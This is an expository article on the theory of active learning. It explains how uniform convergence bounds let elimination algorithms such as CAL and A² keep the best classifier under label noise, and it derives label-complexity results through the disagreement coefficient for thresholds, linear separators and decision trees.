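# Uniform convergence and the survival of the best classifier in active learning

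## How the best classifier can be lost, and how uniform convergence protects it

Active learning is a form of supervised machine learning in which the algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled. A label is the correct answer for an example, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an e-mail. From labelled examples, the algorithm produces a classifier, a rule that assigns a label to any new example. In ordinary, or passive, supervised learning, the algorithm receives a random batch of labelled examples. An active learner starts with a large stock of unlabelled examples and requests labels one at a time, so each answer can influence the next request. This is useful when examples are easy to collect but hard to label. A web crawler gathers millions of pages quickly, as Hanneke (2014) notes in *Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, but a person has to read a page to decide whether it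 is news.

Much of the theory concerns learners that start with a fixed set of candidate classifiers, discard those that do badly on the labels requested so far, and request further labels only for examples on which the remaining candidates disagree. Because real labels contain errors, the best candidate may do badly on the few examples the learner happened to ask about. If the learner then discards it, later labels may not reveal the mistake. The standard protection is uniform convergence, a type of statistical result that limits the gap between measured and true error for all candidates at once. Its general form is due to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. The learner can use this limit to work out how much worse than the others a candidate must do before it can be safely discarded.

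### The setting

Each example x has a label y, either +1 or −1, and the pairs (x, y) are independent draws from an unknown distribution D. The learner sees x but must request y. It looks for a classifier in a fixed set H, called the hypothesis class, for example all the lines that split a plane. The true error of a classifier h, err(h), is the probability that h mislabels a fresh draw from D. The learner cannot compute err(h) because D is unknown, but it can compute the empirical error, êrr(h), which is the fraction of a given labelled sample that h mislabels.

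The target classifier h* is the classifier in H with the lowest true error, ν, which need not be zero or even small. The excess error of h is err(h) − ν. A learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a classifier with excess error at most ε. Its label complexity is the number of labels it requests to do so. Here δ is the allowed probability that at least one of the statistical bounds the learner relies on is wrong.

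Active learning research uses two sets of assumptions. In the realizable setting, some classifier in H is always right, so ν = 0. In the agnostic setting, there are no assumptions about how the labels arise. Annotators may make mistakes, the label may be partly random even given x, or H may be too limited to express the true rule. The literature calls all of these noise, and they look the same to the learner because in each case h* sometimes contradicts a label.

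### Elimination without noise

The algorithm from which most later ones descend is for the realizable setting. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, called it selective sampling, and later authors call it CAL after their initials. It keeps a version space V, the set of classifiers not yet eliminated, which at the start is all of H. The region of disagreement is the set of examples on which at least two classifiers in V give different labels. CAL takes unlabelled examples one by one and treats each as follows:

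1. If all classifiers in V give x the same label, CAL records that label and requests nothing.
2. If they differ, CAL requests the true label and removes from V every classifier that gives the other one.

On the line from 0 to 1, the classifier with threshold w labels x as + when x ≥ w and as − otherwise. If a point at 0.2 is labeled − and a point at 0.7 is labeled +, only thresholds between those two points fit both labels. The label of any new example outside that interval is already known, so CAL requests labels only for examples inside it. If the learner can choose the midpoint each time, the procedure becomes binary search. Dasgupta calculates in *Two faces of active learning* that binary search needs about 20 labels where a passive learner needs a million.

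In the realizable setting, CAL never removes h* from V. Suppose h* is in V before some step. If CAL infers the label, V does not change. If CAL requests the label, the answer is h*(x), because h* is never wrong, so CAL does not remove h*. By induction, h* stays in V. This argument uses no probability. CAL can safely remove a classifier after one mistake because the assumption ν = 0 means that h* never makes one.

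Sampling bounds are needed only to show that CAL eliminates the bad classifiers. Every label that CAL infers is also correct, since h* is in V and all classifiers in V agree on that label. After n examples the learner therefore has n correctly labelled random examples, though it requested only some of the labels. Suppose H contains N classifiers. A classifier with true error above ε agrees with all n labels with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). By the union bound, the probability that any such classifier survives is at most N·e^(−εn), which falls to δ once n reaches ln(N/δ)/ε. With N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, that takes 991 examples.

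How many of those examples need a label depends on how fast the region of disagreement shrinks, and the usual measure of this is the disagreement coefficient θ. The distance between two classifiers is the probability that they label a fresh example differently. For a radius r, we compute the probability that at least one classifier within distance r of h* disagrees with h* on a fresh example, and divide it by r. The coefficient θ is the largest value of this ratio over all radii above some cutoff. For thresholds on uniformly distributed data, θ is 2, because classifiers within distance r of h* have thresholds at most r to the left or right of its threshold, so their disagreements with h* cover a region of probability 2r. For intervals of width w on the same data, θ is the larger of 4 and 1/w.

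Hsu (2010), in *Algorithms for Active Learning*, and Tosh, in *Active learning*, both use θ to bound the number of labels needed. In Tosh's version, every surviving classifier after t examples lies within some distance r_t of h*, where r_t is of order (d log t + log(t/δ))/t and d is the VC dimension, a measure of H's richness defined below. The learner requests a label for the next example only if some classifier within r_t of h* disagrees with h* about it, which has probability at most θ·r_t. Summing over t gives roughly θ·d·log(1/ε) labels, up to smaller logarithmic factors, while a passive learner needs at least on the order of d/ε labels.

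CAL does not always save labels. Hanneke describes a learner searching for an axis-aligned rectangle in the plane, with + inside and − outside, when the target rectangle has probability zero. Every label is −. A rectangle small enough to contain only the next example is still consistent with all the labels seen so far, so that example is always in the region of disagreement. CAL still keeps h*, but it requests every label.

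Cohn and his co-authors also tested the idea on neural networks. They trained two networks consistent with the data, one labeling as few points positive as possible and the other as many as possible, and requested labels where the two disagreed. On a task of predicting whether an electrical power system was secure, training on 500 random examples plus 2,000 chosen this way in one round gave an error of 4.21%, compared with 4.82% for 2,500 random examples. They computed the labels by solving equations, so noise was not an issue.

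### What one wrong label does

In the threshold example, suppose the data are uniformly distributed, h* is at 0.5, and a single annotation error puts a + on the example at 0.3. CAL then removes every threshold above 0.3, including h*. All remaining classifiers label everything beyond 0.3 as +, so CAL requests no more labels there. It continues to request labels below 0.3, and the correct − labels it receives eliminate lower thresholds until only those near 0.3 remain. With more labels, CAL therefore converges to the threshold at 0.3, which differs from h* on a fifth of all inputs.

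Such accidents are almost certain over a long run. If each requested label contradicts h* with probability 5%, independently of the others, the chance that h* is still in the version space falls below one half after 14 requests and below 1% after 90. The error rate of h* on requested labels can also be much higher than ν. If h* errs on 1% of all examples, and all of those lie in a region of disagreement that has shrunk to 10% of the distribution, then h* errs on 10% of the examples whose labels CAL requests. *Agnostic Active Learning* (Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford, 2006) calls most active learning strategies "noise seeking" because searching for a boundary leads them to request labels near it, where labels are often least reliable.

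Hsu calls the assumption of a perfect classifier (ν = 0) "a self-fulfilling delusion" in active learning. When the assumption is wrong, a passive learner will often detect the error because no classifier in H fits its data. This can't happen in CAL, because it requests a label only when classifiers in V disagree about it, so at least one classifier remains whichever label it receives. The labels it infers fit the remaining classifiers by construction.

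### Uniform convergence

The obvious fix is to judge classifiers on their error over many labels and discard only those that do clearly worse than the rest. It is hard to tell which ones are clearly worse, because empirical errors vary from sample to sample. For now, suppose the learner has n labelled examples drawn at random from D, as in passive learning.

For one classifier h, fixed before anyone looks at the data, Hoeffding's inequality gives

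Pr( |êrr(h) − err(h)| > γ ) ≤ 2e^(−2nγ²).

With δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.14 for 100 examples, 0.043 for 1,000 and 0.014 for 10,000. The inequality applies to averages of independent quantities, and for a fixed h the mistakes on different examples are independent.

Hoeffding's inequality does not directly apply to a classifier that the learner picked because of its low empirical error. Sutherland (2025), in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes*, points out that the choice depends on the whole sample, so the chosen classifier's mistakes on different examples are no longer independent. Suppose 1,000 classifiers guess labels by independent coin flips. Each has a true error of one half, but on ten examples there is about a 62% chance that at least one labels all ten correctly. If we applied Hoeffding's inequality to that classifier as though it had been fixed in advance, we would wrongly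 conclude that its true error is probably well below one half.

Uniform convergence avoids the problem by covering every classifier beforehand. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, a fact known as the union bound. If H has N members, the chance that any of them has a gap above γ is therefore at most 2N·e^(−2nγ²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for γ gives

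γ = √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in H has an empirical error within γ of its true error. The bound therefore holds for whichever classifier the learner picks, even if the choice depends on the data.

γ grows slowly with the number of classifiers N, because it depends on N only through its logarithm. With n = 20,000 and δ = 0.05, γ is 0.010 for a single classifier, 0.016 for a thousand and 0.021 for a million. But for modern models even the logarithm is large. Sutherland counts every possible setting of the bits in a 100-megabyte neural network as a separate classifier and finds that a bound of this kind would need about 28 billion examples to guarantee an excess error of at most 20% with a probability of only one half.

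For an infinite class, such as all thresholds on a line, the sum over N is useless. Two classifiers that label every example in a sample identically have the same empirical error on it, so the relevant count is the number of distinct labellings that H can produce. *A general agnostic active learning algorithm* (Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni, 2007) defines the shattering coefficient S(H, n) as the largest number of ways H can label n points. There are 1,048,576 possible labellings of 20 points. Thresholds produce 21 of them, one for each place where the switch from − to + can fall, and intervals produce 211.

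The VC dimension d is the largest number of points that H can label in every possible way. For thresholds d = 1: a single point can get either label, but of two points the left one can never be + while the right one is −. For intervals d = 2, since no interval contains the outer two of three points and misses the middle one. Sauer's lemma connects the two quantities. If H has VC dimension d, then for n ≥ d

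S(H, n) ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) ≤ (en/d)^d,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k points out of n. Up to n = d the count can double with every added point. Beyond that it grows no faster than a power of n, and the logarithm of a power of n is small next to n. Thresholds and intervals meet the first bound exactly.

One obstacle remains. Classifiers that agree on the sample can still have different true errors, so counting labellings of the sample does not directly control the gap. The proof deals with this by imagining a second random sample of the same size and comparing the empirical errors on the two, which stands in for comparing empirical with true error. Only 2n points are then in play, H can label them in at most S(H, 2n) ways, and the union bound runs over those. In the version that Tosh gives, with probability at least 1 − δ all classifiers in H satisfy |êrr(h)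 − err(h)| ≤ γ with

γ = 1/n + √( (ln(4/δ) + d·ln(2en/d)) / n ).

The term d·ln(2en/d) is the logarithm of Sauer's bound for 2n points, and it replaces the ln N used for a finite class. With n = 20,000 and δ = 0.05, γ is 0.028 for thresholds and 0.070 for a class of VC dimension 10. Other versions of the bound are tighter when the errors are small, and the Dasgupta–Hsu–Monteleoni algorithm relies on one of them.

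### The basic guarantee

Suppose, then, that every classifier in H has an empirical error within γ of its true error. Let ĥ be the classifier with the lowest empirical error, and let the learner eliminate every classifier whose empirical error is more than 2γ above that of ĥ. The target h* survives, by three inequalities:

- êrr(h*) ≤ ν + γ, because h* does not look more than γ worse than it is.
- ν ≤ err(ĥ), because no classifier in H has a lower true error than h*.
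- err(ĥ) ≤ êrr(ĥ) + γ, because ĥ does not look more than γ better than it is.

Together, these inequalities give êrr(h*) ≤ êrr(ĥ) + 2γ, which is the condition for h* to remain a candidate. Given only these bounds, a smaller threshold could eliminate h*. The sample may overstate the error of h* by γ and understate the error of an equally good rival by γ, so that their empirical errors differ by 2γ.

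The same bound limits how bad the survivors can be. For any classifier h that the learner keeps:

- err(h) ≤ êrr(h) + γ, because h does not look more than γ better than it is.
- êrr(h) ≤ êrr(ĥ) + 2γ, because h survived.
- êrr(ĥ) ≤ êrr(h*), because ĥ has the lowest empirical error.
- êrr(h*) ≤ ν + γ, because h* does not look more than γ worse than it is.

Altogether err(h) ≤ ν + 4γ, so every survivor has excess error at most 4γ. The survival step adds nothing to the bound for ĥ itself, so its excess error is at most 2γ.

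Only h* needs a limit on how far its estimated error can rise above its true error. The other classifiers need a limit only on how far their estimated errors can fall below their true errors. Sutherland therefore uses N one-sided bounds for the class and one more for h*, which divides the failure probability into N + 1 parts and replaces ln(2N/δ) with ln((N + 1)/δ). In the example below, this lowers γ only from 0.0163 to 0.0157, so the two-sided bound is convenient and only slightly looser.

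The bound must hold uniformly over the class, not just for h*, because the learner compares the empirical error of h* with the lowest empirical error in the class, which may belong to any classifier. Suppose h* has true error 0.10 and empirical error 0.11, a difference within γ = 0.016, while a rival with true error 0.20 has an empirical error of 0.05 by luck. The learner keeps only classifiers with empirical error up to about 0.083, so it discards h* even though the bound for h* held. The coin-flipping classifiers show how easily chance can give one rival in a large class such a low empirical error.

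If ν were known, a learner could keep every classifier with empirical error at most ν + γ, and a bound for h* alone would be enough to ensure that h* survives. CAL is an example. It assumes that ν = 0, so h* makes no mistakes on any sample and the margin γ is unnecessary. Guaranteeing that the other surviving classifiers are good would still require a bound that covers them.

Numbers show what tolerance of noise costs. Take N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and n = 20,000. Then

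γ = √( ln(40,000) / 40,000 ) ≈ 0.016,

the elimination threshold 2γ is about 0.033, and every survivor has excess error at most about 0.065. On 20,000 examples the threshold amounts to some 650 mistakes: a classifier goes only if it makes over 650 more mistakes than the best performer, where CAL would have removed it for one. In the realizable setting the same 20,000 examples would bring every survivor's error below 0.0005. The gap widens as the demands rise, because γ shrinks with the square root of n. To bring every survivor within 0.01 of ν the agnostic learner needs about 850,000 examples, against the 991 of the realizable case.

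### When the learner chooses the sample

All of this assumed a random sample from D, but an active learner chooses examples based on the labels it has already seen. Dasgupta calls the resulting sampling bias the most fundamental challenge of active learning. He illustrates it with a common heuristic that repeatedly fits a classifier to the labels so far and requests the label of the point nearest its boundary. In his example, the data form four groups on a line. The two outer groups hold 90% of the data, and two small groups between them hold 5% each. A small initial sample may well come entirely from the outer groups. The first boundary then falls in one of the small groups, and so does every later request, so the learner never discovers that it is mislabeling the other small group. Even with unlimited label requests, it converges to a threshold with 5% error, although another threshold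 has 2.5% error.

That learner never eliminates anything explicitly, but the 2γ rule would not have helped if the sample did not represent the distribution. Suppose h* errs only on a region A of probability 0.05, and a rival g errs only on a separate region B of probability 0.20, so their true errors are 0.05 and 0.20. On 20,000 random examples, the gap of about 0.15 far exceeds the threshold of 0.033, and the learner correctly discards g. If the learner instead requests labels only in region A, h* is wrong on every example and g is right on every example. Their empirical errors are then 1 and 0, so the 2γ rule discards h* as soon as γ falls below one half. Extra labels from A do not help, since they shrink γ and leave the gap at 1.

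Uniform convergence still holds here, but for the distribution of examples inside A. The empirical errors exactly match the true errors under that distribution, and g is the better classifier under it. Balcan and colleagues identify this as the main challenge that separates agnostic from realizable active learning. In the realizable setting, an example from anywhere rules out every classifier it contradicts, so the learner can choose its queries freely. In the agnostic setting, an error rate is meaningful only relative to the distribution that produced the sample.

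The two classifiers in the example differ exactly on A and B together, a region of probability 0.25. On labels drawn at random from that whole region, h* would err 20% of the time and g 80%, so h* would correctly rank ahead of g. The A² algorithm of Balcan and colleagues draws its labels this way.

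## A²: eliminating classifiers by upper and lower error bounds

A², short for Agnostic Active, is a version of CAL that tolerates noise. Like CAL, it keeps a version space V and requests labels only in the region of disagreement. But it removes a classifier only when a random sample of labels from the whole region shows with high confidence that another classifier in V has lower error. Balcan and colleagues presented it as the first active learning algorithm that works under arbitrary noise, assuming only that the examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

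### One round of A²

Let R be the region of disagreement at the start of a round, and Δ the probability that a random example falls in R. Let err_R(h) be the probability that h mislabels a random example from R. A² uses a labelled sample from R to compute a lower bound LB(h) and an upper bound UB(h) on err_R(h) for every classifier h in V. By uniform convergence, all of these bounds hold at once with high probability. In the simplest case, LB(h) is êrr(h) − γ and UB(h) is êrr(h) + γ, where êrr is the empirical error on this sample.

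A round then goes as follows:

1. Draw unlabelled examples from D, discard those outside R, and request labels for the rest.
2. Compute LB and UB for every classifier in V from all the labels of this round.
3. Remove every classifier whose LB exceeds the smallest UB in V.
4. If the survivors' region of disagreement has probability below Δ/2, start a new round with that region as R and an empty sample. Otherwise go back to step 1 and add more labels to the sample.

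Each new batch has one more than twice as many examples as the current sample, so the sample grows from 1 label to 4, 13, 40 and so on. Checking whether an example lies in R requires no label, only a comparison of the surviving classifiers. But A² needs a large supply of unlabelled examples, since it keeps only a fraction Δ of them.

With the simple bounds, step 3 removes h when êrr(h) − γ exceeds êrr(ĥ) + γ, where ĥ has the lowest empirical error in V. This is the same 2γ rule, applied to labels from R.

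R stays the same throughout a round, even after step 3 removes classifiers. If A² moved to the smaller region after every batch, the sample would mix examples from several distributions, and the empirical error would not estimate the error under any one of them. For the same reason, each round starts with an empty sample. The drawback is that A² never reuses labels from earlier rounds.

### Why the target classifier survives

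Suppose that all the bounds hold, that h* is in V, and that no classifier in V has a lower error on R than h*. Then for every h in V

LB(h*) ≤ err_R(h*) ≤ err_R(h) ≤ UB(h).

The lower bound of h* is therefore no greater than the smallest upper bound in V, so step 3 keeps h*. As with the 2γ rule, a bound for h* alone would not be enough.

It remains to show that h* is the best classifier in V on R. Being the best on the whole distribution does not guarantee this, as region A in the earlier example showed, but the region of disagreement has a property that A lacked. Split the true error of a classifier into the part inside R and the part outside:

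err(h) = Δ·err_R(h) + (1 − Δ)·err_out(h),

where err_out(h) is the probability that h mislabels a random example from outside R. All classifiers in V give the same label to every example outside R, so err_out is the same number for all of them. When we subtract the errors of two classifiers in V, that part cancels:

err(h) − err(h*) = Δ·(err_R(h) − err_R(h*)).

The left side is never negative, so the right side isn't either, and no classifier in V has lower error on R than h*. In the first round V is all of H, which contains h*. Each round keeps h* in V, so by induction it survives to the end.

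In the earlier example, the errors of h* and g differ by 0.6 on a region of probability 0.25, so their true errors differ by 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15.

The cancellation works only among classifiers still in V. An eliminated classifier might be right everywhere in R and wrong everywhere else. On a sample from R, its upper bound would be close to zero, so if step 3 took the minimum over all of H, it could eliminate h*. Step 3 therefore has to take the minimum over V alone.

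### Many bounds, one failure probability

The proof assumed that all the bounds hold, but A² computes new ones after every batch in every round, and each computation can fail. The number of computations is not known in advance, so A² can't simply divide δ into equal parts. Balcan and colleagues instead give the k-th computation a failure probability of δ/(k(k+1)). Because

1/(k(k+1)) = 1/k − 1/(k+1),

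the sum over all k collapses to 1, and the parts add up to exactly δ. By the union bound, every computation succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ, however long the algorithm runs.

The later shares are tiny; with δ = 0.05, the hundredth computation gets about 0.000005. This increases γ only a little, because γ depends on the failure probability only through its logarithm. For 1,000 classifiers and 20,000 labels, γ rises from 0.016 to 0.022 when the failure probability drops from 0.05 to 0.000005.

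The region R is random because it depends on earlier labels, but each round draws fresh examples. Once R is fixed, these examples are independent draws from D restricted to R, so the uniform convergence bound still applies.

### When A² stops

A² stops when

Δ·(smallest UB − smallest LB) ≤ ε

and returns the classifier with the smallest UB. The error of that classifier on R is at most the smallest UB, and the error of h* on R is at least the smallest LB. By the formula for the difference between two survivors, the returned classifier has excess error at most ε. (In mid-round, the published pseudocode multiplies by the probability of the survivors' region instead of Δ. That probability can be as low as Δ/2, in which case the argument gives only 2ε.)

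A² needs fewer labels because of the factor Δ. If R has probability 0.1 and ε is 0.01, the bounds inside R need only be 0.1 apart, and the number of labels grows with the inverse square of that gap. Balcan and colleagues call one consequence "almost contradictory": A² can sometimes find a classifier within ε of the best using fewer labels than it would take to estimate that classifier's own error to within ε. This is possible because the surviving classifiers err equally often outside R, so A² can compare them without estimating their error there.

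For some problems R hardly shrinks, and A² then has no advantage over a passive learner. Balcan and colleagues show that it doesn't lose much either. Let m be the number of labels that a passive learner needs to bring UB(h) and LB(h) within ε of each other for every h. In the first round Δ is at most 1, so m labels are enough to stop. In the second round Δ is at most 1/2, a gap of 2ε is enough, and for the usual bounds this takes at most m/2 labels. The third round takes at most m/4, and so on. The total is at most

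m + m/2 + m/4 + … < 2m.

Here m has to be larger by a logarithmic factor, because the later computations use smaller failure probabilities. So A² needs at most about twice as many labels as passive learning analyzed with the same bounds, for any class of classifiers and any kind of noise.

### Thresholds with little noise

How many labels A² saves depends on how many it needs to halve R. Balcan and colleagues work this out for thresholds on a line, under any distribution of the examples, when ν is below ε/16.

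Here R is the interval from the lowest surviving threshold to the highest. The conditional distance between two thresholds is the probability that a random example from R falls between them. If A² removes every threshold at conditional distance 1/4 or more from h*, the survivors extend over at most a quarter of R's probability on each side of h*. Their region of disagreement then has at most half the probability of R, which ends the round.

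The noise has to be low enough for A² to recognise those distant thresholds. All the mistakes of h* might lie inside R, so err_R(h*) can be as high as ν/Δ. As long as Δ is above ε, this is below 1/16. Consider a threshold h at conditional distance 1/4 or more. On the examples where h and h* give different labels, exactly one of the two is wrong. It is h, except on examples that h* mislabels, so

err_R(h) ≥ 1/4 − err_R(h*),

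and the errors of h and h* on R differ by more than 1/4 − 2/16 = 1/8. With the simple bounds, LB(h) is at most 2γ below err_R(h) and UB(h*) is at most 2γ above err_R(h*). Step 3 therefore removes h once 4γ is at most 1/8, that is, once γ ≤ 1/32.

This precision is the same in every round, and ε affects only the number of rounds. For ε = 0.01, seven halvings reduce Δ to 1/128, or about 0.008. The surviving classifiers then differ on less than 1% of all examples, so each has excess error below ε, and A² can stop without requesting another label.

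With the VC bound given earlier and δ = 0.05, γ falls below 1/32 by the tenth batch of a round at the latest, after 29,524 labels. For ε = 0.01, A² needs seven rounds and at most about 207,000 labels. For ε = 0.001, it needs ten rounds and at most about 295,000 labels. A passive learner that relies on the same bound needs about 787,000 labels for ε = 0.01 and 98 million for ε = 0.001.

That comparison is too favorable to A². When ν is this small, a passive learner can use a version of the bound that is tighter for low error rates, and then needs only on the order of 1/ε labels, up to a logarithmic factor. At ε = 0.01, about 20,000 labels are enough, far fewer than the guarantee for A² requires. The advantage of A² is that its label count grows more slowly as ε shrinks. Making ε ten times smaller multiplies the passive count by about ten, but adds only three or four rounds to A².

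### When noise is high

If ν is larger than ε, the halving argument stops working before A² reaches its goal. The argument requires err_R(h*) to be below 1/16, which is certain only while Δ is above 16ν. Once Δ falls to 16ν, h* may err on so much of R that A² can no longer distinguish distant thresholds from near ones. R may then stop shrinking, in which case A² must keep drawing labels from the same R until the stopping rule applies.

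With Δ near 16ν, the bounds inside R have to come within about ε/(16ν) of each other, which takes on the order of ν²/ε² labels, up to logarithmic factors. This can still be far fewer labels than passive learning needs. For ν = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, γ has to reach 0.0031 in the last round, while a passive learner with the same bound needs 0.0005. The last round therefore takes about 39 times fewer labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. The saving disappears as ν approaches one half.

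No active learner can do fundamentally better than A² in the worst case. Kääriäinen (2006), in *Active Learning in the Non-Realizable Case*, proved that for some distributions any active learner needs on the order of ν²/ε² labels. The argument reduces learning to determining which way a coin is biased. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) notes that it takes on the order of 1/β² tosses to tell a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 + β from one with probability 1/2 − β.

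To see how ν affects the number of labels needed, suppose H has only two classifiers, which differ on a region A of probability 2ν. Outside A both are always right. Inside A one labels everything + and the other labels everything −, while the true label is + with probability either 1/2 + β or 1/2 − β. The better classifier has a true error just under ν, and the other has an excess error of 4νβ. If β is slightly above ε/(4ν), the learner has to find out which is better, and that takes on the order of 1/β², or 16ν²/ε², labels from A. Labels from outside A don't help the learner choose, and each label from A is another toss of the same coin. For ν = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, β is 0.025, so the learner needs on the order of 1,600 labels. A passive learner would need about 8,000, since only a fifth of its examples fall in A, and active learning can't improve on this by more than a factor of five.

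This barrier can appear even when the labels are not random. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning Through Abstention*, note that a learner may still need on the order of 1/ε² labels when the labels follow a fixed rule exactly, if that rule lies outside H. Two classifiers in H are enough for this too. The paper gets around the barrier by allowing the classifier to abstain on some examples.

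However, a high ν alone does not slow A² down. Suppose an annotator flips each label of h* independently with probability 0.1, so that ν = 0.1. Wherever another classifier h disagrees with h*, h is wrong 90% of the time and h* is wrong 10% of the time. A threshold at conditional distance 1/4 then has an error on R that is 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2 above that of h* in every round, however small R is. A² therefore continues to halve R far below 16ν, and the number of labels again grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. The lower bound applies to problems in which the labels that matter are close to coin flips. In *Rates of Convergence in Active Learning*, Hanneke (2011) studied A² under intermediate conditions that limit how common such near-random labels are, and proved convergence rates strictly better than the known passive ones if the disagreement coefficient θ is finite.

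### From thresholds to other classes

For thresholds, survivors close to h* leave only a small region of disagreement. This can fail in other classes, and θ measures how badly. *A Bound on the Label Complexity of Agnostic Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2007) introduced θ in the first general analysis of A². Before then, there was no nontrivial bound on the number of labels needed in the agnostic setting for hypothesis classes in general.

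The disagreement coefficient θ is the largest ratio of the probability of the region of disagreement around h* to the radius r, over all r above a cutoff. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (2026) puts the cutoff at ε, while Hanneke's 2011 paper uses 0 in its main definition. A cutoff at ε loses little, since any classifier within ε of h* has excess error at most ε. It also ensures that θ is at most 1/ε, because no probability exceeds 1.

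By this definition, classifiers within distance r of h* have a region of disagreement of probability at most θr. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz (2010), in the lecture notes *Active Learning: Disagreement Coefficient*, use this to extend the halving argument to any class. If every survivor lies within Δ/(2θ) of h*, their region of disagreement has probability at most

θ · Δ/(2θ) = Δ/2,

and the round is over. A² therefore has to remove the classifiers that are further away than that. Since survivors disagree only inside R, a distance of Δ/(2θ) on the whole distribution is a conditional distance of 1/(2θ) on R. A classifier beyond it has an error on R that exceeds that of h* by at least

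1/(2θ) − 2ν/Δ.

While Δ is above 8θν, this is more than 1/(4θ), and step 3 removes the classifier once γ ≤ 1/(16θ). For N classifiers and a failure probability δ′ for this one computation, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give a sample size of

n = 128·θ²·ln(2N/δ′).

For thresholds, where θ is 2, the formulas give the same results as above: a conditional distance of 1/4, a precision of 1/32, and guaranteed halving while Δ is above 16ν.

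The square of θ appears because the number of labels grows with the inverse square of the precision. It also affects the last phase. When R stops shrinking at a probability of about 8θν, the stopping rule requires a precision of order ε/(θν), which takes on the order of θ²ν²/ε² labels. Leaving out logarithmic factors, A² needs about

θ²·(ν²/ε² + log(1/ε))·(d + log(1/δ))

labels in total. The algorithm of Dasgupta, Hsu and Monteleoni lowers θ² to θ, and Hanneke's 2025 algorithm removes θ from the leading term altogether.

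The proof that h* survives does not depend on θ, so h* survives even when θ is large, and A² does not need θ as an input. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz give a simpler version of the algorithm that takes θ and an upper bound on ν as inputs. It stops halving when Δ reaches 8θν, then draws one last sample and returns a classifier with error at most 2ν.

#### Linear separators

A linear separator through the origin labels x by which side of a plane x falls on. Suppose the examples are uniformly distributed on the unit sphere in d dimensions, where d is also the VC dimension of this class. The distance between two separators is the angle between their planes divided by π, so separators within distance r of h* are tilted from it by at most πr. They can disagree with h* only on points within that angle of its plane. These points form a band around the sphere's equator with half-width sin(πr), or about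 πr for small r.

In high dimensions, most of the sphere lies near any given equator. Balcan and colleagues use a lemma that makes this precise: for c between 0 and 1, a band of half-width c/√d has probability between c/4 and c. Setting c = πr√d shows that the region of disagreement has probability between about πr√d/4 and πr√d. Dividing by r gives the range that Hanneke proved,

π√d/4 ≤ θ ≤ π√d.

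In 100 dimensions, θ therefore lies between about 8 and 31. Although a slight tilt of the plane affects few examples, all the slight tilts together affect many. Before θ had a name, Balcan and colleagues found in their original analysis that A² needs on the order of d² log(1/ε) labels for this problem, up to logarithmic factors in d and 1/δ, if ν is below ε/(16√d). The formula above agrees with this, since θ² contributes one factor of d and the richness of the class contributes the other.

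Distributions close to uniform have a similar θ. Hanneke shows that if changing the distribution multiplies the probability of every set of examples by a factor between λ and 1/λ, for some λ between 0 and 1, then θ changes by a factor of at most 1/λ². For example, if no probability changes by more than a factor of two, θ can grow at most fourfold.

Other classes are much worse. Mannor and Shalev-Shwartz describe a finite class in which each classifier other than h* differs from h* on a single example, and no two differ from it on the same one. If there are N of these classifiers and N equally likely examples, each classifier is within distance 1/N of h*, but on every example one of them disagrees with h*, so θ equals N. A² has to examine the whole distribution even after it has established that every surviving classifier is almost identical to h*.

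#### Decision trees

A decision tree labels an example by a series of tests on its features, such as whether feature 3 is at most 5. Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which assigns the label. Decision trees are among the most widely used classifiers, but until recently no one had calculated an explicit bound on θ for them. Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees*, derive one for a finite dataset of n points. For trees with at most q tests on any path from the root to a leaf, they prove that

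θ = O((ln n)^q),

where the constant depends on q and on the number of features. Their lower bound grows like (ln n)^(q−1), so the result is at most one logarithm too high.

The proof assumes that no path tests the same feature twice and that the data fill a regular grid, with one point for each combination of whole-number feature values up to some limit.

A grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points illustrates the effect of the rule against repeated tests. Suppose h* labels every point − and the trees have two tests per path. If a path tests each feature only once, each test cuts off one side of the grid, so a leaf holds a rectangle in one corner. A rectangle with few points must be short, narrow or both. At each corner, the rectangles of at most 1,000 points together cover about 7,000 points, so the ratio is about 7 for one corner and at most 28 for all four. If a path may test a feature twice, a leaf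 can hold any single column, such as the one where feature 1 equals 412. Each column contains 0.1% of the points, and together the columns cover the grid, so θ is at least 1,000. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues show that with repeated tests, θ grows at least like n to the power 1/D for any dataset of n distinct points with D features.

The grid assumption matters just as much. If the points lie on a diagonal, with all features of the i-th point equal to i, then the tests "feature 1 is at least i" and "feature 2 is at most i" isolate the i-th point without using a feature twice. A tree can thus single out any point, so θ is at least n, as in the finite class above. If some grid points count up to λ times as much as others (λ now being at least 1), the bound on θ still holds after multiplying it by λ².

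Soltani Moakhar and colleagues combine this bound with an algorithm closely related to A². The algorithm also samples from the region of disagreement and eliminates classifiers by LB and UB, but it aims for an error of at most (1 + ε)ν instead of ν + ε. It measures progress by the radius of the version space. If the radius fails to halve, even the best classifier must err on at least about 1/(16θ) of the examples in the region. Because that error is so high, the algorithm can achieve a relative margin of ε with one last sample, on the order of θ²/ε² labels up to the usual factors, and it returns the classifier that does best on that sample. If ν is zero, it returns a classifier that makes no mistake on the dataset.

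For decision trees under the two assumptions, the number of labels grows only with a power of ln n, but the power is high. The bound contains the factor (ln n)^(2q+2). With two tests per path this is (ln n)^6, which is larger than n until n reaches about 24 million. For smaller datasets, the guarantee is weaker than what a learner gets by labelling every point. This is only an upper bound, so the algorithm may need fewer labels in practice. The researchers ran it on the threshold problem, which is a tree with a single test on one feature, using 10 million points with 10% label noise. It succeeded in more than 90% of runs with much smaller samples than the proof requires.

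### The cost of keeping the version space

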